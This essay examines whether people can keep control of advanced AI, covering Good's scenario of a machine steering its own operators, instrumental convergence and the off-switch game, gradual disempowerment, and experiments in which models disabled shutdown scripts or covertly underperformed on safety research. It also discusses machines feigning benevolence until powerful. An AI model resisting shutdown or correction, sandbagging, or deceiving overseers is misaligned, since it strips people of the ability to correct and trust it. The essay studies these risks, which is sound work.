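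Checking a machine by its past performance also works poorly for rare disasters. If a machine makes 3,000 decisions without a serious error, and the decisions are independent and typical of its future work, its owners can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand decisions. To be equally confident that it fails in fewer than one in a million, they need about three million such decisions. A company can collect that record for a spam filter, but nobody can collect one for nuclear attacks. An officer who receives a missile warning therefore needs to know what the warning is based on.

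Lean avoids this problem because it checks every step of a proof instead of a sample. Mathematicians can leave the 17 million lines unread because they need to understand only the final statement and the kernel that checks the steps, which is small enough that a person can understand both. The same approach could work for other machines whose task people can state exactly, such as a program that must never open two valves at once.

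Lem's advisers could not have used this approach, because they wanted a prosperous country without unpleasant surprises, and nobody knows how to define that precisely enough for a program to check every proposal against it. For tasks like this, people have to combine partial checks with partial understanding, and limit how much a machine can do before someone has looked at the results.

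## Why people might be unable to switch the machine off

People who dislike what a machine is doing can usually switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought people should feel greatly humbled even if this worked.

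People might be unable to switch the machine off for two unrelated reasons. They may come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do them more harm than leaving it on, even if it is perfectly obedient. A machine that nobody needs may still keep people away from the switch, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

### A brake that nobody knows when to use

Human advisers could veto anything proposed by Lem's economic regulator, which lowered the birth rate by promoting a medicine against tooth decay. Lem arrived at this arrangement by considering a proposal from Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of cybernetics in business, to run a steel mill with a machine. It would adjust production to every change in costs or demand, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. Lem asked whether such a mill would be entitled to devour its competitors, as an animal might. Beer had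 left questions like this to a board of owners above the machine.

Lem thought the board only seemed to solve the problem. If the machine had to consult the owners about every decision that might hurt somebody, it would no longer be regulating the mill. If it didn't have to consult them, it would lay off workers and cut wages by itself, and it might bring down a country's economy by running the mill so well that every competitor went bankrupt. A machine that took account of workers and competitors would produce steel less efficiently, so the owners would have a reason to prefer one that ignored them.

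This led him to a larger machine that would impose labour law and fair competition on all the smaller ones. Its brake has the same weakness. If advisers used it often, they would make the regulation worthless and could throw society into chaos, but if they used it rarely, they would let harmful policies through. In most cases they would not know whether a policy was harmful.

A veto also leaves the problem unsolved, so the machine looks for another solution. Lem expected it to try encouraging later marriages, then financial rewards for small families, then something more roundabout. Suppose the advisers recognise a harmful proposal nine times out of ten. If the machine brings them seven versions of a harmful policy and they judge each one independently, there is about a 52 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Even if the machine isn't trying to deceive them, the harmful policies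 that get through will tend to be those whose harm is hardest to see.

Lem also asked whose interests the advisers would represent. He pointed out that a society's goals change, so a machine that served them at first could later work against them. In his deliberately absurd example, people discover after a hundred years that what made them prosperous also causes every sixth child to have a short tail. By then, presumably, nobody would remember how to run the economy without the machine.

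### Good's well-paid operators

lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, quotes Good's 1970 reply to people who proposed switching off the power. Good described how an ultraintelligent machine might keep itself running:

1. It recommends who its operators should be. It selects older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs, and advises paying them well.
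2. It replaces the operators with robots.
3. It gets people to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks".
4. If necessary, it later has the authorities imprison or execute them.

People would carry out the early steps themselves because each looks like ordinary staffing advice, but the story doesn't explain why the machine would try to stay on. Good concluded only that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. Elections work partly because politicians don't choose who counts the votes, so his comparison suggests a rule he did not mention, that a machine should have no say in who controls its switch. This rule is easy to follow while people still make appointments without a machine's advice.

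Good made these remarks in a survey of the history and future of computers, where he also mentioned "press-button peace", a proposal for computerised cooperation between countries. Nobody would dare to switch off a computer that kept the peace, however obedient it was.

He wanted someone to start an association to consider the dangers, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In 1982 he suggested that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that stood in the way of an ethical machine. This is circular in the same way as asking a machine how to keep it under control.

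Rivalry between countries makes dependence harder to avoid. lukeprog also quotes Cade, who argued in 1966 that if a government restricted a superhuman machine's information, it would get poor advice, but if it did not, it would in effect surrender the country to the machine. Any country that accepted the machine's leadership would quickly dominate the others, so they would have to accept it too. Vinge made a very similar argument about competition, but Cade applied it to government.

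### Joy's case for giving up some knowledge

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's, but whose reasoning Joy found hard to dismiss. Kaczynski argued that people would never deliberately hand power to machines, but might drift into relying on them for so many decisions that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

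Joy worried about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of things on the scale of molecules. The products of these technologies might copy themselves, and someone who knew enough could misuse them without rare materials or a large factory. He therefore proposed that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. This was radical for someone in his profession, since it meant choosing what Lem had called a defeat, though the novelist Samuel Butler had gone much further in 1863 by calling for the destruction of every machine.

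In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that a restrictive global treaty on AI would be difficult to enforce, because AI would bring a competitive advantage and, if well designed, could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war. They preferred to look for ways of building AI that would keep its good intentions as it improved itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued in 1988 that a culture has to keep growing to survive, because sooner or later it will face a deadly virus or an asteroid.

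They were right that a treaty would be hard to enforce, but that doesn't make the research any safer. Their reply also omits an advantage of Joy's proposal, which is that a technology is easiest to give up before anyone depends on it. A society that waits for clear evidence of danger may find that it depends on the technology too much to stop.

### How dependence could spread

The fullest recent version of this worry comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, no machine rebels, and AI may improve only in small steps. The argument runs roughly as follows:

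1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want.
2. They do so partly because people vote, shop and go on strike, but also because they need people's work. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.
3. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions stop needing people.
4. Companies and countries that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
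5. The institutions keep running, but less and less for people's benefit, until people can no longer influence them.

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so people do most of the producing and most of the buying. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers earn 60. If output then grows tenfold while the workers' share falls to 10 per cent, they earn 100 units. They are two-thirds richer, but their share of the economy is a sixth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Few people would complain about it at the time. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

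States might change in a similar way. Governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily than governments that live on taxes, and a government that lived on AI profits might be able to do the same. Soldiers and officials can also refuse an order, which limits what any ruler can do. An automated army that obeyed every order would remove that limit.

Part of the argument is that people stop training for a job when they expect a machine to take it over, which makes the machine harder to switch off over time. For example, a hospital with twenty radiologists might buy a program to read its scans and stop replacing the one radiologist who retires each year. If it switches the program off after one year, nineteen people have to do the work of twenty. After ten years, ten people have to do it, and after twenty years nobody is left, even though the off switch still works.

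Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to protect people from another may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that doesn't need them instead of on employers. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. They propose at least measuring it, for example by recording what share of major corporate decisions AI makes.

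### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for combining uninterrupted technical progress with a gradual loss of human influence. That combination needs defending, because people who are losing influence may interrupt the progress. Some are already trying to do so. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community.

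Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's opposition, so the example is better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent loss of control.

The need for people's work is also probably not the main reason governments look after them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one after living partly on oil for half a century. But both examples come from societies that still need most adults for something. Nobody has tried running a democracy without that need, so there is no direct evidence about whether it would survive.

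Power might also pass to the few people who own the machines. Only the owners could then switch the machines off, so most people would still lose control. The remedy would lie in ordinary politics and law rather than in computer science.

The argument is a strong explanation of why people would lose more and more by switching the machine off, even if the switch still worked. It is much weaker support for the prediction that people will never recover their influence, because that would require every attempt at resistance to fail.

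### An argument about handing over decisions

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

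Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

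Rivals of Anthropic's chief had already spoken up, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said that curing cancer in exchange for all future agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the belief in a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who held it welcomed a handover.

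Amodei answered the same day in a long post, much of which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing a society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thought more automation would often save lives. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

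Anthropic's CEO also attacked rival executives for repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). This is a fair point, since OpenAI also builds agents that do more and more work without supervision.

Amodei's distinction is clear for any single task, but dependence builds up over many tasks. Government by AI could come about without a vote in parliament if hospitals, power companies and ministries each automate one job after another. At Amodei's own company, Anthropic, for example, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive advanced models entirely by itself, but he did not say where the limit should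 be.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Like Lem's advisers, they would keep the formal right to decide without knowing what they were deciding. Amodei's defence of democracy and Altman's defence of human agency don't address this problem, because both concern who has the authority to decide.

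### Why a machine might keep itself running

So far, the machines have done nothing to protect themselves, but Good's story assumed that one would. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained why a machine would protect itself even without fear, ambition or a survival instinct.

A machine might stop people from switching it off because it couldn't finish its task once it was off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot chooses whatever action gives it the best chance of fetching a cup of coffee. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before the coffee arrives, so it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If it first blocks the switch, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so it will block the switch.

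In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this part of a general thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, because these help with almost any goal. They include staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the same final goal. For example, a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from changing that goal to making tea, because it would then fetch less coffee. People who only wanted to correct a machine could therefore meet the same resistance as people who wanted to switch it off.

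The argument also makes good behaviour weaker evidence that a machine is benevolent. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that a machine with harmful goals might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop, because people would destroy it if they discovered its goals earlier. Until then, people would see the same good behaviour from it as from a benevolent machine.

A machine can resist being switched off only if it can represent the switch, predict what happens when someone uses it, and act to prevent that. A chess program doesn't react when its owner reaches for the plug, because it represents only the board. A general-purpose AI agent with access to a computer system comes much closer to meeting these conditions.

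### Objections to the argument about shutdown

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued in 2015 that machines would have no urge to preserve themselves unless somebody built it in. The coffee robot is a counterexample, because it would block its off switch in order to fetch the coffee, even though nobody gave it such an urge. A stronger version of LeCun's argument is that developers can train a machine to accept shutdown as part of its task. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee unless someone stops it has no reason to block the switch. The difficulty is making sure that training has produced this goal and not a slightly different one.

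Others question how many goals favour self-preservation. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that such agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep their desires unchanged and give them more options later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that the argument gives at most weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

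This is a serious objection to the claim that most possible goals lead to resistance, but it is less reassuring about the goals that companies actually give their machines. Companies want their agents to finish long tasks, and nearly every long task goes better without interruption. Many tasks are modest, though. A robot that has to fetch one cup within ten minutes gains very little from taking over a power station.

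In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to change a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a machine has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

### The off-switch game

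Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the machine a positive reason to leave the switch alone. Their model has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action, but does not know for certain how good it would be for the human. It has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it proceed or switches it off.

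Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the robot waits, a human who knows what is good for her allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −20. Waiting is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by waiting, because the human's decision tells it something it did not know. In general, if U is the value of the action to the human, the gain from waiting compared with the robot's next best option is

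min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

If the human is perfectly rational, the robot's gain from letting the human decide is the smaller of two quantities: the good it would give up by switching itself off and the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the example these are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

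The result depends on several assumptions:

1. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human.
2. It is uncertain what that is, and its probabilities are sensible.
3. The human knows what the action would do and decides according to her own interests.
4. Waiting costs nothing.
5. The robot has no other way to learn what she wants.
6. Switching it off does no damage.

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about the robot's aim. The coffee robot would gain nothing from learning that its owner would rather not have the coffee, because its goal is to get the coffee, not to do what is best for her. If developers could reliably give a machine the aim of doing what is best for people, they would already have solved much of the problem of control.

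### When waiting stops paying

People also make mistakes. Suppose the human has the same chance of stopping a good action as of allowing a bad one. With the same values of +10 and −20, the results are:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
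| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure it is right should ignore a person who is wrong one time in twenty. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified but disastrous if it isn't, and the people at the switch can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether it is. A small loss from waiting for the person's decision also gives a very confident robot reason to ignore them. If the robot is 80 per cent sure, waiting is still worthwhile when the delay loses 3 units of value, but at 99 per cent it isn't worthwhile if the delay loses more than 0.2.

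Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a kinder model of human error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve, the gain from waiting is then

σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value. R measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's true value, and C is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The more uncertain the robot is, the more reason it has to wait for her decision. If the robot is confident and her decisions are erratic, it does better to act without her. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the child switch it off.

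*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates a preference to the robot. When the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain what she wants.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more as the number of possible actions grew. The researchers also admit that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

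The assumption that switching the robot off does no damage fails when people depend on it. Suppose a hospital relies on the robot so heavily that switching it off is worth −30. If the robot's action turns out to be worth −20, a well-informed human will still allow it, because −20 is better than −30. She will never use the switch, even though it works and the robot would obey, so waiting for her decision is worth 4, the same as acting at once.

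### What experiments have found

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control would become. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so the judgement about abilities may be out of date.

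In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program and carried on, even when they were told not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, a model did this up to 97 per cent of the time.

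That behavior closely resembles the coffee robot's, but the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in 2025 and told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. The models they tested had apparently resisted because they were trying to finish the assignment, not because they had a separate goal of staying on. This is good news about those models, although users can't be expected to foresee every conflict between instructions.

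An AI can also resist control in less obvious ways than blocking a switch. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. By contrast, Anthropic found no sign that the models that broke into outside systems during its cybersecurity tests had goals beyond the assigned task.

None of these findings shows how often deployed systems resist their operators, because experimenters choose situations in which resistance is likely. The risk in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations arise, which the experiments do not measure. Suppose a model blocks its shutdown in half of the cases where it has a reason and an opportunity, but only one task in a million provides both. It would then block its shutdown once in every two million tasks on average, or 50 times a day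 in a service that handles 100 million tasks a day.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better or worse than it would in real use. And if a model disables a program on a test computer, that does not show that it could stop an engineer from cutting the power to a data centre, or that it has any aim that lasts beyond the task.

Operators could learn more by occasionally switching deployed systems off without warning, as hospitals test their emergency generators by cutting the mains power. They would find out whether a system did anything to prevent the shutdown, and how long their staff could manage without the system.
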